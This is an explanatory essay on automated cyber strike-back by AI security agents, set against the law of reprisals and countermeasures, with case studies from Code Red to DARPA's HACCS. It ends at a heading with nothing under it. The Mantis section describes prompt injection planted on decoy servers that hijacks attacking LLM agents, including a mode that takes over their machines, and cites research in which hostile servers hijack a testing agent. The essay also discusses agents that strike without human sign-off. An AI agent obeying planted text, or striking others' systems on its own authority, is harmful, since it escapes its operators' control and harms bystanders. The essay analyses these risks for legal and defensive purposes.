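# Automated cyber strike-back and the law of reprisals: authority, warning and proportionality in AI security systems

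## Striking back at intruders and the law of reprisals

Strike-back is action a defender takes inside computers it does not own, in response to an intrusion. Security specialists also call it hacking back or counter-intrusion. A company that finds a thief in its network might follow the stolen files to the thief's server and delete them there, or disable the server. In the United States, most lawyers think federal computer-crime law forbids private parties to do this. A State that does it may breach duties it owes to the State where the server is located.

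The law of reprisals is the set of international rules on answering a wrong with an act that would ordinarily be a wrong itself. States developed it over several centuries, mostly in disputes about seized property, border raids and the conduct of armies. Lawyers who apply it ask who made the decision, whether the other side was warned, how the response compares with the original wrong, and whether it ended in time. Those questions now matter to people who buy and run security software. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal someone gave it, can find the source of an intrusion and hit back before a duty officer has finished reading the alert. Whoever switches on such a system has to settle the legal questions beforehand, because there may be no time during the attack.

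### From blocking to destroying

The mildest response to an intrusion is blocking, in which the defender refuses the intruder's traffic, closes the hijacked account or takes an infected machine off the network. Decoys are the next step up. A honeypot is a fake server or file that no honest user has any reason to open, so any access to it triggers an alarm. A related device, the dye packet, automatically encrypts a file when an intruder opens it or copies it out, so the thief can't read it.

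Tracing is the technical work of finding which machines and people carried out an intrusion. A defender can do much of this work inside its own network, by recording all the traffic that enters and leaves and studying where it comes from. Tracing can also extend outside that network. For example, a defender can hide a beacon in a file that it expects the thief to take. When the thief opens the file, the beacon runs the defender's code on the thief's machine and sends back the machine's location.

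The stronger responses all take place outside the defender's own network. Copying data back means entering the server where the intruder has stored the stolen files and retrieving them. Disabling means stopping the intruder's machine for a time, for instance by flooding it with traffic or locking its files. Destroying means wiping the machine or the data on it, as some booby-trapped files do to the thief's computer.

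*So You Want to Hack Back*, a US legal guide from Aspen Digital, an arm of the Aspen Institute, draws the line at the same point on the ladder. Of the eight tactics it reviews, it rates dye packets, traffic recording and honeypots permissible because they touch only the defender's own systems, and it rates beacons, booby traps, flooding and malware "likely impermissible" without government authorisation or oversight. It leaves some room for argument about the tactics in the middle. A company could argue in court that it never entered the thief's computer, since the thief brought the beacon there and the company sent it no commands afterwards. A company can also achieve a similar result lawfully through a court order. In 2020 Microsoft obtained one in the US against the operators of Trickbot, a network of infected computers, and used it to disable the internet addresses of the servers that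 controlled them.

Active cyber defence is a wider term than strike-back, and writers disagree about how wide. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, applied it to everything between passive protection and outright offence, including decoys, and warned against treating it as a synonym for hacking back. The German security researcher Sven Herpig reserves it for technical measures that a government carries out or mandates. A bank's honeypot would count as active cyber defence in the American usage but not in Herpig's. The broad sense is more useful for sorting tools because it places decoys and counter-attacks on one scale and shows how far apart they are. Some firms were already well along that scale by 2017, when a Carnegie Endowment analysis described companies engaging attackers both inside and outside their own networks.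 The analysis recommended guiding principles for active defence that would still exclude hacking back.

The argument for striking back is deterrence. An intruder who expects to lose a server, or to find the stolen data corrupted, may decide that the attack is not worth the trouble, and Aspen Digital accepts that a well-made trap can in theory harm only the thief. But intruders route their attacks through rented cloud machines, commercial privacy services and hacked home routers, so the computer that seems to be attacking often belongs to someone who knows nothing about it. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, give this as a reason why hacking back could be "reckless and unfair". Even a correct hit can damage systems connected to the target, and the intruder may hit back in turn. These dangers don't arise when defenders act only within their own networks, which is why the network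 boundary matters so much in law and in engineering.

### What counts as a reprisal

A reprisal is an act that would normally be unlawful but is lawful because it answers an earlier unlawful act and meets set conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the word only for wartime acts, which lawyers call belligerent reprisals. These are breaches of the law of war that are exceptionally considered lawful because their purpose is to make the enemy end a breach of its own. The practice is paradoxical, since one side breaks the rules to make the other keep them, and Darcy (2003), in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, finds it unsurprising that treaty-makers have narrowed it over time.

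A reprisal is meant to stop an enemy's violations of the laws of war, whereas revenge is meant to make the enemy suffer for them. The Lieber Code, the rules that the Union government issued to its army in 1863 during the American Civil War, allowed retaliation only as "protective retribution", never as mere revenge, and only after a careful inquiry into what had happened. The Oxford Manual, which the Institute of International Law adopted in 1880, also ruled out reprisals once the offender had repaired the injury. A commander who only wants the violations to stop can accept both limits, but they would get in the way of one who wants revenge.

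Self-defence, by contrast, permits a State to use force to repel an armed attack. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks points out in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* that most States set a high threshold for treating a cyber operation as an armed attack. Many hostile operations therefore break international law without giving the victim any right to respond with force, and the rules descended from reprisal matter most in those cases.

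Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, so it needs no legal excuse. A State may, for example, expel diplomats, stop voluntary aid or impose an embargo that no treaty forbids. Darcy describes retorsion as an answer to lawful conduct. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of jurists who codify international law for the United Nations, looked only at the response. If the response breaches no obligation, it is retorsion, even when it answers a serious wrong. The Commission's test is easier to apply, since a State knows more about its own act than about the other side's. Sources also use the terms differently. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, uses "retaliation" for what others call retorsion, while in Darcy's account retaliation can mean any response to another State's earlier conduct.

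### Naulilaa

The classic statement of the conditions for reprisals comes from an arbitration between Portugal and Germany over events in 1914 at Naulilaa, a Portuguese fort in southern Angola. Three Swiss arbitrators gave their award on 31 July 1928, and a German law journal published it as de Meuron, Guex and Fazy, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929).

Portugal was still neutral in the autumn of 1914. German South West Africa, now Namibia, was at war, worried about its food supply, and shared a border with Portuguese Angola. Its governor, Seitz, sent a senior official, Schultze-Jena, to the frontier with about twenty men to ask the Portuguese for permission to import food and open a postal route through Angola. On 16 October they camped beside the river Cunene, on ground that turned out to be Portuguese. A Portuguese lieutenant, Sereno, rode out and told them to leave. After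 a courteous discussion, Schultze-Jena agreed to go with him and explain himself to the district captain.

The two sides spoke through the German party's interpreter, Jensen, who barely knew Portuguese. He understood that the captain was at Naulilaa, about an hour's ride away, when the captain was actually at Cuamato, some fifty kilometres from the fort. When the party reached Naulilaa on the morning of 19 October, Sereno ordered breakfast for his guests, and Schultze-Jena asked where the captain was. Sereno showed them his written order to bring the Germans in. Jensen took it for a letter that had just arrived, and Schultze-Jena, now suspicious, refused to go farther and got on his horse. Sereno grabbed the bridle. According to every witness except Jensen, Schultze-Jena then pointed his carbine at Sereno and another officer drew a pistol. Sereno, who was unarmed, ordered his men to fire.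 Schultze-Jena and two officers died, and the Portuguese interned Jensen and a German soldier for the rest of the war.

Seitz responded with force. Between 31 October and 15 November, German troops destroyed the fort of Cuangar and several smaller posts along the border. On 18 December an expedition took Naulilaa after a hard fight, then withdrew the next day. The Portuguese commander pulled his forces back, local peoples revolted in the area they had left, and Portugal had to send a large expedition in 1915 to recover it. The arbitrators found no proof that German agents had stirred up the revolt, but thought it was very probably connected with the Portuguese defeat.

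Germany argued that these attacks were lawful reprisals. The arbitrators rejected this on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. They held that a reprisal requires an earlier act contrary to international law, and that Portugal had committed none. The deaths resulted from a chain of misunderstandings, some imprudence by Schultze-Jena and a gesture that Sereno could take for a threat to his life. Portugal was entitled to intern the two prisoners because a neutral State may intern armed men from a country at war who cross its border.

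A reprisal must also follow a demand that has gone unanswered. Seitz had German radio stations broadcast uncoded news of the killings over several nights, and Germany argued that the Portuguese could have treated this as a demand for an explanation. The arbitrators disagreed because German officials had only told one another about the offence, without asking Portugal for anything, and the Portuguese seemed never to have heard the messages. Germany could have made a demand by sending a man with a letter under a flag of truce from any of its border posts.

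The arbitrators considered proportion last. Some writers of the 1920s had stopped treating it as a requirement. The arbitrators did not decide whether a reprisal must roughly match the offence, because even on the loosest view a response out of all proportion to its cause was unlawful. They counted six acts of reprisal for one unplanned shooting.

The arbitrators did not address whether a colonial governor had the right to order reprisals. This made no difference to the claim, because the Treaty of Versailles made Germany answerable for the acts of any German authority.

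The same award dealt with an earlier incident that is relevant to people who build automated defences. On 24 August 1914 Weck, the commander of a German post in East Africa, attacked the Portuguese post of Maziua in Mozambique because he had heard a rumour that Portugal had entered the war. His governor had already ordered the border posts to hold off until the facts were clear, but the order went out by radio, which Weck's post did not have, and the ordinary telegram that followed arrived too late. Germany accepted responsibility in principle. The arbitrators added that the Germans should have remembered Maziua and shown some moderation in Angola two months later.

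### From reprisal to countermeasure

In 1928 lawyers still used "reprisal" for any unlawful act of self-help that answered a wrong, armed or unarmed, in peace or in war. The UN Charter of 1945 split this category by forbidding States to use force against one another, with self-defence as the main exception. Armed reprisals in peacetime no longer had a legal basis, but belligerent reprisals, those taken during war, survived. States also continued to answer breaches by unarmed means, such as suspending a treaty right. From the late 1970s international judges and arbitrators increasingly called these unarmed responses "countermeasures", in disputes including those over transatlantic air traffic and the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran.

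The International Law Commission settled the usage of "reprisal" and "countermeasure" in 2001, when it finished its rules on State responsibility, which determine when a State answers for a breach and what follows. Its commentary reserves "reprisal" for international armed conflict and uses "countermeasure" for the rest of what reprisals once covered. When one State breaks an obligation it owes to another, the injured State may take a countermeasure by temporarily not performing an obligation it owes in return. It may do so only to induce the responsible State to stop the breach and make good the damage, and it may not use force. It may act only against the responsible State, and if the measure also violates a third State's right, that violation remains unlawful.

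In Deeks's example, one State wrongly bars its treaty partner's airlines, and the partner bars the first State's airlines for as long as the breach lasts. The response need not be of the same kind as the breach, so a State may answer a hostile cyber operation with trade measures, or the other way round. She also notes that the articles are not a treaty. Many States regard them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what States do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States has relied on the articles in court but holds that some of them go beyond custom.

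The fullest modern statements of the law on belligerent reprisals come from the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, ordered rocket attacks on central Zagreb that killed seven people and wounded more than 200. He presented them as retaliation for a Croatian offensive. In 2007 the judges refused to treat the attacks as lawful reprisals and listed the conditions a reprisal must meet. Other judges of the tribunal had drawn up a similar list in 2000 in the Kupreškić case, which concerned attacks on Muslim civilians in Bosnia. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces the key passages of both judgments. The conditions for the two kinds of response compare as follows.

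| Condition | Belligerent reprisal | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wrong | The enemy has already violated the law of war. *Martić*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law | The target State has committed a wrongful act that injured the State now responding. Article 49, International Law Commission |
| Authority | A decision at the highest political or military level. *Kupreškić* and *Martić*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law | The injured State decides; the article names no particular office. Article 49, International Law Commission |
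| Warning | A prior and formal warning that has failed to end the violations. *Martić*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law | A call to comply, notice of the decision and an offer to negotiate; urgent measures may go ahead without the notice and the offer. Article 52, International Law Commission |
| Last resort | Only when all other means have proved ineffective. *Martić*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law | No separate rule; the call to comply must come first. Article 52, International Law Commission |
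| Proportionality | Not excessive compared with the enemy's unlawful act. *Kupreškić*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law | Commensurate with the injury, in view of the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Article 51, International Law Commission |
| Ending | As soon as the enemy's violation stops. *Kupreškić* and *Martić*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law | As soon as the responsible State has stopped and made reparation. Article 53, International Law Commission |

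### A hospital under attack

A hypothetical case can illustrate these conditions. An intruder has entered a hospital group's network and is encrypting its files one by one, leaving staff unable to read them. Within 90 seconds, the AI agent guarding the network traces the attack to a rented server in another country, also used by 300 other customers. The agent has found a way into the server and can cut the intruder's session, suspend the whole server for six hours, or erase it.

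All three options are strike-back because each acts on a machine the hospital group does not own. On the ladder, cutting the session and suspending the server are both forms of disabling, and erasing is destruction. The options differ most in whom they affect besides the intruder. If the agent works as intended, cutting the session affects only the intruder. The suspension takes 300 strangers offline for six hours, and the erasure may permanently destroy data belonging to some of them.

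The trace has identified a machine but not who was using it, and the rental account may be stolen. Lawyers use "attribution" to mean the finding that an act counts as the act of a particular State, and nothing learned in those 90 seconds is close to enough for that finding. Also, only States may take countermeasures, and the hospital group is a private body. Governments once issued letters of marque and reprisal, commissions that allowed a private person to seize foreign property in response to a wrong, but the group has no such commission.

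The remaining question is who approves the strike. A person on duty could look at this server and these three options and approve one before the agent acts, which is a sign-off. Or the group's management could have approved a whole category of strikes months earlier, leaving the agent to choose among the options alone. Under this standing authorisation, the agent can strike before the person on duty has time to respond.

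## Automated strike-back systems, built and proposed

The hospital group's agent is invented, but people have been striking back at attacking machines since the late 1990s. Karnow (2003), in *Strike and Counterstrike*, a lawyer's paper for a security conference, collected some early cases. When activists flooded Pentagon websites in September 1998, the Pentagon reportedly targeted their browsers and made their computers restart. In December 1999, the web-hosting company Conxion found that someone was flooding a client, the World Trade Organization, with page requests, and set its server to send them back, which crashed the attacker's machine. Conxion's staff had to notice the flood and change the settings themselves. Later designers wanted software that would detect attacks and strike back without staff involvement.

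### Worms against worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without help from users. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 computers that the Code Red worm infected in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. No administrator could write to the owners of that many machines, and some programmers decided to act without involving them.

One strike-back script ran on a defender's web server and responded to Code Red II, a worm that left a backdoor on every server it infected. When an infected server probed the defender's, the script used the backdoor to disable the infected server. Karnow had the story second-hand and wrote only that the script "reputedly" worked this way.

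Other programmers wanted to repair the infected machines. On 1 September 2001 someone posted the code of a program, Code Green, to a public security mailing list. According to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching will it make the world safe from worms*, the program's author, who used the name Herbert HexXer, left readers to assemble and run it and accepted no responsibility for any damage. Another programmer, Markus Kern, wrote a similar program, CRclean, and deliberately broke it before its release. Both programmers wanted to push owners to patch their machines.

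Welchia went further two years later. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later Welchia spread through the same flaw and tried to install the patch for it. CBS News' *Vigilante Justice In Cyberspace* reported that Welchia clogged networks as it searched for machines to patch. The searching caused the harm, so a more careful repair would not have prevented it. Welchia targeted machines with the flaw whether or not they had attacked anyone, so it was not a response to anything their owners had done.

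### Symbiot's rules of engagement

Symbiot, an 18-person company in Austin, Texas, brought strike-back to market in spring 2004. Its product, iSIMS, ran on servers inside the customer's network, and Netcraft's *DDoS counterstrikes prompt debate* reported that the company would sell it by subscription. InternetNews' *Plan to Fight Back Against Hackers Causes Stir* described it as artificial intelligence software that analysed network patterns. Much of what it did was ordinary, such as pooling data from all customers, tracking attackers and giving each incident a risk score.

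Symbiot's executives also published a paper, *On the Rules of Engagement for Information Warfare*, and said they had based their approach on the military doctrine of necessity and proportionality. The company used the word "countermeasures" for every response, starting with simple blocking, so its usage is unrelated to the term's meaning in the law of State responsibility.

The technology news site Datamation reported how the responses escalated. The software would first assess the risk, gather information about the attacker and confirm the attacker's identity. If the attack was intense, long or harmful enough, the customer's security manager could block the traffic, divert it or send the attack data back to its source. The manager could also gain access to the attacker's system and disable, destroy or take control of it. Beyond that, Symbiot offered pre-emptive strikes on a source known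 to organise attacks, and said the retaliation could be "far in excess of the attack that the aggressor has underway". Retaliation on that scale is hard to reconcile with the proportionality the company claimed, and it would fail even the loosest test in the Naulilaa award.

Symbiot told CBS News that the decision to act always lay with the client, but its published rules were less clear. *Counter DoS* (Baldwin, 2004), a message to a mailing list for network operators, summarised the rules soon after they appeared. People in an operations centre would help to trace the offenders and, before any active defence began, would notify the offenders' internet providers but not the offenders themselves. Where there were several offenders, and neither providers nor authorities had stepped in, the rules allowed a flood of traffic in return, possibly an automatic one.

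Critics focused on hijacked machines. Symbiot's president, Mike Erwin, argued that an infected computer which its owner no longer controlled was "no longer an innocent bystander". George Bakos, a security expert at Dartmouth College, replied that a defender cannot know what a machine is worth to its owner, which might be an emergency service, a hospital or a utility. Erwin's argument supports stopping the machine from attacking but doesn't justify destroying it, because the owner still depends on the machine's data and services.

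Symbiot gave its customers no legal indemnity and would not say whether any of them had used the strongest options. In June 2005 its vice president, Hurley (2005), looked back on the dispute in *Self Defending Networks, Aggressive Network Self-Defense, and Vigilantes on the net*. He now presented strike-back as one part of a graduated set of responses and hoped that OpenSIMS, an open-source project, would supply the framework for them. He named no Symbiot customer that had struck back.

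### MonsterMind

In an interview published by *Wired* in August 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents on US surveillance, described MonsterMind, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) reprinted part of the account. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected foreign attacks and stop an attack from entering the country.

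Programs that blocked attacks in this way had existed for decades. MonsterMind was new in that it would "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to the passage quoted by the civil-liberties group Statewatch. Snowden did not explain what the return fire would do to the machine it hit. He objected that attackers often route attacks through computers in innocent third countries and can fake an attack's origin, so an automatic reply could start a war by accident.

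Snowden's account is the main public evidence for MonsterMind, and it leaves open whether the NSA ever finished the system. MonsterMind is the clearest example of a standing authorisation because, as he described it, the official who switched it on would in effect have approved every later strike, against countries that nobody could name in advance.

### HACCS and other people's networks

The fullest public design is in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA wanted software to counter botnets, which are groups of computers that someone has infected and controls without their owners' knowledge. The software would search the internet for infected networks and identify the devices in them. It would then enter those networks through publicly known flaws and release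 an autonomous agent. The agent would move from device to device until it could stop the malicious program, and then shut itself down.

DARPA wrote that the system had to work even when owners did not know about the infection and took no part in removing it. Defense One (2018) described the aim as disabling the malware without the owners "ever knowing". DARPA's reason was that asking so many owners first would take too long.

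DARPA also set requirements for safe operation. It wanted bidders to identify infected networks and their devices with 80% accuracy in the first 16-month phase, 90% in the second and 95% in the third. Bidders were also to increase the share of the agent's code they had verified from 30% to 95%. Each agent would follow "rules of operation", written limits on where it could go and when it had to stop. Bidders had to write these rules in a formal language by the second phase and prove by the third that the system obeyed them.

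Even at the final accuracy target, the system would misjudge one case in twenty. Some of those errors would be missed infections, which change nothing, but others would be false alarms that send an agent into a clean network. DARPA planned for this by requiring the agent to shut down when it found no botnet, but by then it would already have broken into a stranger's network. The percentage does not show how many of the errors would be false alarms, the only kind that affects owners of clean networks.

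In *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, a briefing to possible bidders, the programme's manager, Keromytis (2017), called earlier operations of this kind "unreliable and unsafe", listing Welchia among them, and noted that most botnet machines lay outside US jurisdiction. Asked whether the programme covered power grids and factories, he said it did, and that the rules of operation would settle whether and how an agent should act there. Asked whether the government would need authority for offensive operations, he said that doctrine, operational authority and the legal framework lay outside the technical scope, and that the technology would go to partners who already had the legal authority to use it.

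Under this division of labour, engineers can prove that an agent obeys its rules, but the proof is of little use if the rules permit something unlawful. HACCS also differs from ordinary strike-back because its trigger is an infection, and the infected network need not have attacked the United States or anyone else.

HACCS was scheduled to run for four years from April 2018 and end with a demonstration in a military exercise. Packet Forensics received $1.2 million under the programme in August 2018, and Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* reported a $7.9 million contract for Kudu Dynamics. The same publication's *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* later reported a further $10 million order for Packet Forensics. In 2020 the defence publisher Janes reported a DARPA official's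 view that HACCS was making progress. Public accounts don't establish whether any operational command took the system over.

### Turning an attacker's AI agent against itself

Attackers have since begun to use AI agents built on large language models. These agents decide what to do next by reading the responses of the system they are attacking. Language models are poor at separating the material they read from the instructions they are supposed to follow, so text planted on a server can redirect them. Security researchers call this prompt injection and usually treat it as a flaw. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used it as a defence in Mantis, a system they describe in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*.

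Mantis surrounds a real server with decoy services that look easy to break into. It responds only when a visitor exploits a weakness planted in a decoy, which the researchers took as reasonable evidence of malice. The decoy then replies with text that is hidden from human readers but that an AI agent reads and tends to obey. The defender chooses the text's purpose beforehand. In the stalling mode, the text leads the agent into an endless maze of fake folders, where the agent wastes time and money. In the counterstrike mode, it leads the agent to hand over control of the machine the agent runs on.

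The researchers tested Mantis in a closed environment against three openly available attack agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose three very easy practice machines as targets, because easy targets give the defence the least time to work, and ran each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the strongest agent broke into each machine in at least nine of ten attempts. With it, the attackers succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved the defender's chosen aim in about 95%. Most of Mantis's failures occurred when an agent mishandled its attack on the decoy, gave up and turned to the real service.

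The maze is on the defender's own system, which the attacker's agent enters, whereas the counterstrike mode gives the defender a foothold on somebody else's machine. The possible legal defence for beacons, that the defender sent no commands afterwards, would fail here, because Mantis confirms its control by running a test command on the attacker's machine. In the researchers' design, Mantis might notify a person only after this test. Either that person or an automated system could then take over, and the automated system could seize the machine or collect intelligence. A person who joins at this point can decide what happens next, but Mantis has already entered the machine.

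The counterstrike also added little protection. In the published results, with a fake file server as the decoy for both modes, stalling worked in 143 of 150 runs and the counterstrike in 148. The comparison is rough because success was measured differently for each mode, but a defender who only wants to stop the attack loses very little by staying inside the network. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that a careful attacker can run the agent on a sealed-off machine that holds nothing worth seizing, which weakens the counterstrike but not stalling.

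The 95% figure is for models and agents from 2024, and builders of such agents have since learned to expect this kind of trap. In August 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed that hostile web servers could hijack the researchers' own security-testing agent, which could give an attacker access to the tester's system. The researchers then built several layers of protection against this. Attackers can add similar layers, so a defender should not assume that Mantis would work as well today. But Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning also regard prompt injection as a recurring problem of language-model systems that will need dedicated work, much as web developers have had to deal with malicious code hidden in trusted pages.

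Their result also points to a risk in strike-back itself. A defender's agent that enters an intruder's server has to read what it finds there, and the intruder may have written some of it to hijack the agent. A hijacked agent could strike a target the intruder chose, using the defender's tools and authority.

The systems differ most in when a person could last influence the response. Only Symbiot's design clearly required a person to approve a counterstrike, and its rules may have allowed an exception.

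| System | Trigger | Effect on the other machine | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red II script, in Karnow | A probe from an infected server | Disables the server | Installing the script |
| Welchia, in CBS News | A machine with the Windows flaw | Enters and tries to patch it | Releasing the worm |
| iSIMS, in Datamation | An attack past a threshold of intensity, duration and effect | Anything from returned traffic to destruction | The security manager's choice of response |
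| MonsterMind, in The Christian Science Monitor | A traffic pattern that suggests an attack | Unspecified return fire | Switching the system on |
| HACCS, in DARPA | Signs of a botnet in a network | Enters the network and stops the malicious program | Approving the rules of operation, unless operators also approve each entry |
| Mantis counterstrike, in Pasquini and colleagues | A visitor exploits a decoy | Gives the defender control | Choosing the mode at set-up |

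### Speed and the case for removing sign-off

The main argument for automatic counterstrike, which Karnow had already set out in 2003, was that only a computer could detect an attack, trace it and disable the source in time to limit the damage. He compared the approach with "launch on warning", the Cold War policy of firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's arrived. His example was the Slammer worm of January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

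AI has since sped up attacks that once needed skilled people at every step. Some researchers now expect highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. These agents would need to be good at both hacking and the operational work of establishing, maintaining and expanding a campaign. If current trends continue, they could match sophisticated criminal groups and possibly intelligence agencies. A defender could use the same abilities to pursue an intruder through other people's machines, with far more freedom than DARPA planned for its agents.

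*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from beginning to end, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It struggled against a hardened network that defenders were actively protecting. Anthropic has released newer models since, so that limit may not have lasted. The result still matters for choosing a defence, because what slowed the model was active protection inside the defenders' own network.

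A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the newest speed figures. They come from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a group of security researchers, which measures the average time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers projected that it would fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. Defenders who planned to install updates over several months now face attackers who exploit a flaw within hours.

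According to the article, a human review step can be both a safeguard and a handicap, and it may protect very little. A reviewer who cannot check the machine's reasoning in the time available only approves what it proposes. Microsoft, for example, hired US-based "digital escorts" to enter code changes for engineers in China who maintained US government systems, and the escorts often didn't understand the changes they were entering. If reviewers approve strikes with as little understanding, the review delays the strike without making it safer.

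The figures measure how soon attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw. They support quick action, but mostly inside the defender's own network, where the natural response is to install updates, block traffic and isolate machines at the same speed. The article's examples from cyber defence concern a person who reviews a proposed software fix. The article gives no measured time for that review, or for a duty officer to approve a strike on someone else's server. Without the approval time, nobody can calculate what is lost by requiring sign-off.

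Karnow pointed out that a victim who disconnects from the internet may suffer exactly the harm the attacker intended. A company under a flood of traffic is offline whether the attacker cuts it off or it disconnects itself, and the argument for acting against the source is strongest in this case. But floods usually come from many hijacked machines, and striking them all would harm many owners. In the hospital case, isolating the infected computers could stop the encryption in seconds, but it may also cut staff off from records they need. The hospital then has to weigh the harm of staying isolated for a few minutes, while a person considers the strike, against the harm of knocking 300 strangers offline for six hours.

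The Cipher Brief article would keep people in some decisions. It separates reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from effects that spread. Where a reviewer cannot really check a decision, it offers operators two honest choices. They can slow the system or narrow its task until a reviewer can check it, or they can accept that the machine is deciding and design the controls and lines of responsibility accordingly. For the hospital, narrowing the task could mean letting the agent isolate machines on its own while a person decides about the server. That person could reasonably be asked to judge one server and three options in a few minutes, a much smaller task than the escorts faced.

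## Which law applies to the strike

Only States can rely on the law of reprisals, so a duty officer's approval means little if the officer's employer has no right to strike. Before considering warning or proportionality, a reviewer therefore has to establish whose act the strike would be and whether it would breach a duty owed to another State. Depending on the answers, the same strike on the same server may fall under the law of countermeasures, the law of war or an ordinary criminal statute.

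### Whose act the strike is

An AI agent cannot hold legal rights or duties. Schmitt (2020) wrote in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that autonomous systems are "not independent actors in the legal system". People program them and decide to use them, and if those people act for a State, the system's actions count as the State's. Schmitt also edited the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but non-binding expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

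The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out whose conduct counts as a State's. Article 4 covers the State's own organs, such as its army, police, intelligence services and cyber agency. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. Article 8 covers people and groups who act on the State's instructions or under its direction or control.

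Under article 7, a State is responsible for the conduct of its organs and empowered bodies even when they exceed their authority or ignore their instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. Consistent with this rule, Germany accepted responsibility for Weck's attack on Maziua, although it went against his governor's orders.

By the same reasoning, a defence ministry cannot disown a strike on the ground that its agent strayed outside its configured limits. Article 7 covers organs, persons and entities, and software is none of these. But the unit that runs the agent is an organ, and the agent's operation is the unit's operation. Schmitt likewise concludes that a military unit's operation is attributable to its State whether or not the unit could have foreseen the consequences.

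Unauthorized acts by contractors are harder to attribute to a State, because article 7 does not cover people who fall only under article 8. According to the Commission's commentary, a State that gives lawful instructions does not usually take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. But it is responsible for conduct that was part of the operation it directed, and for the acts of a contractor who ignored a particular instruction while under its effective control. If a ministry hires a firm to disable one server and the firm's agent also disables neighbouring servers, the ministry could argue that the firm exceeded its orders. The State where the servers are located could reply that the operation the ministry ordered normally carries that risk, and this argument is stronger if the ministry knew that the agent would choose its own route.

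Without such direction, the link to a State is hard to establish. Couzigou (2020), in *Hacking-Back by Private Companies and the Rule of Law*, calls the criteria very strict and unlikely to be met, and notes that in principle even a State-owned company's acts are not attributed to the State. A government that authorises a company to strike back, however, may make the company's strikes its own under article 5 or article 8. In 2013, for example, Singapore amended its computer-crime law so that the government could issue certificates authorising organisations to act against threats to national security, with immunity from prosecution. Singapore has since repealed the power.

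Lack of intent is a weak defence. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* starts from the rule that neither a breach of sovereignty nor a use of force depends on what the State intended. A State that runs an agent is therefore responsible for damage caused by a programming error or an unforeseen reaction in the target network. Schmitt considers a strike on State B that spills over into State C and permanently disables systems there. He argues that the State that made the mistake should bear the loss, since otherwise State C would have no claim to reparation, and that this argument is stronger the less control the striking State kept.

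### State conduct in peace, war and civil war

In peacetime, a State organ acts under the law of countermeasures. Schmitt points out that a countermeasure may fall on private systems in the responsible State that had no part in the intrusion, provided that the aim is to make that State comply with its obligations. This gives a government more choice of targets than a product like iSIMS offered, because the government need not trace the attack back to its source. Software that can only hit the source may therefore be aimed at the wrong target.

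In a war between States, most strikes on enemy computers need no justification as reprisals, because the law of war allows attacks on military objectives such as an enemy command server. The doctrine of reprisals matters only when the strike would itself break the law of war, for example by deliberately wiping a civilian company's data. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. For the States that have joined it, Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the ban to civilians and civilian objects generally. These bans leave few lawful targets for automated reprisals.

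It is doubtful whether the law of reprisals applies in civil wars. *Belligerent Reprisals in Non-International Armed Conflicts* (2014) distinguishes three approaches among States and scholars. Under the "permissive" approach, reprisals remain available because no rule forbids them. Under the "restrictive" approach, the law limits or bans reprisals in civil wars. The Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned this way in 1996, when it inferred a ban on reprisals against civilians from a treaty on civil wars that does not mention reprisals. Under the "extralegal" approach, reprisal is not a legal category in such wars.

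The paper concludes that reprisals against rebels are extralegal. Treaties and custom are silent or open to several readings, so the conclusion rests on the general structure of the law of war and on considerations outside the law. The paper quotes the Red Cross study of customary law, which gives the conclusion some support because it found that the practice on the purpose and conditions of reprisals concerned relations between States and dated from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A government fighting rebels would be unwise to switch on a system that depends on the doctrine of reprisals. It can still strike the rebels' military computers under the ordinary law of war, but if the rebels rent a server abroad, it also owes duties to the State where the server is located.

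When a State directs a company to strike, the strike is the State's act, so the State must meet whichever conditions would apply to a strike by its own organs. The State's direction gives the company no right that it could use on another occasion.

### A company acting alone

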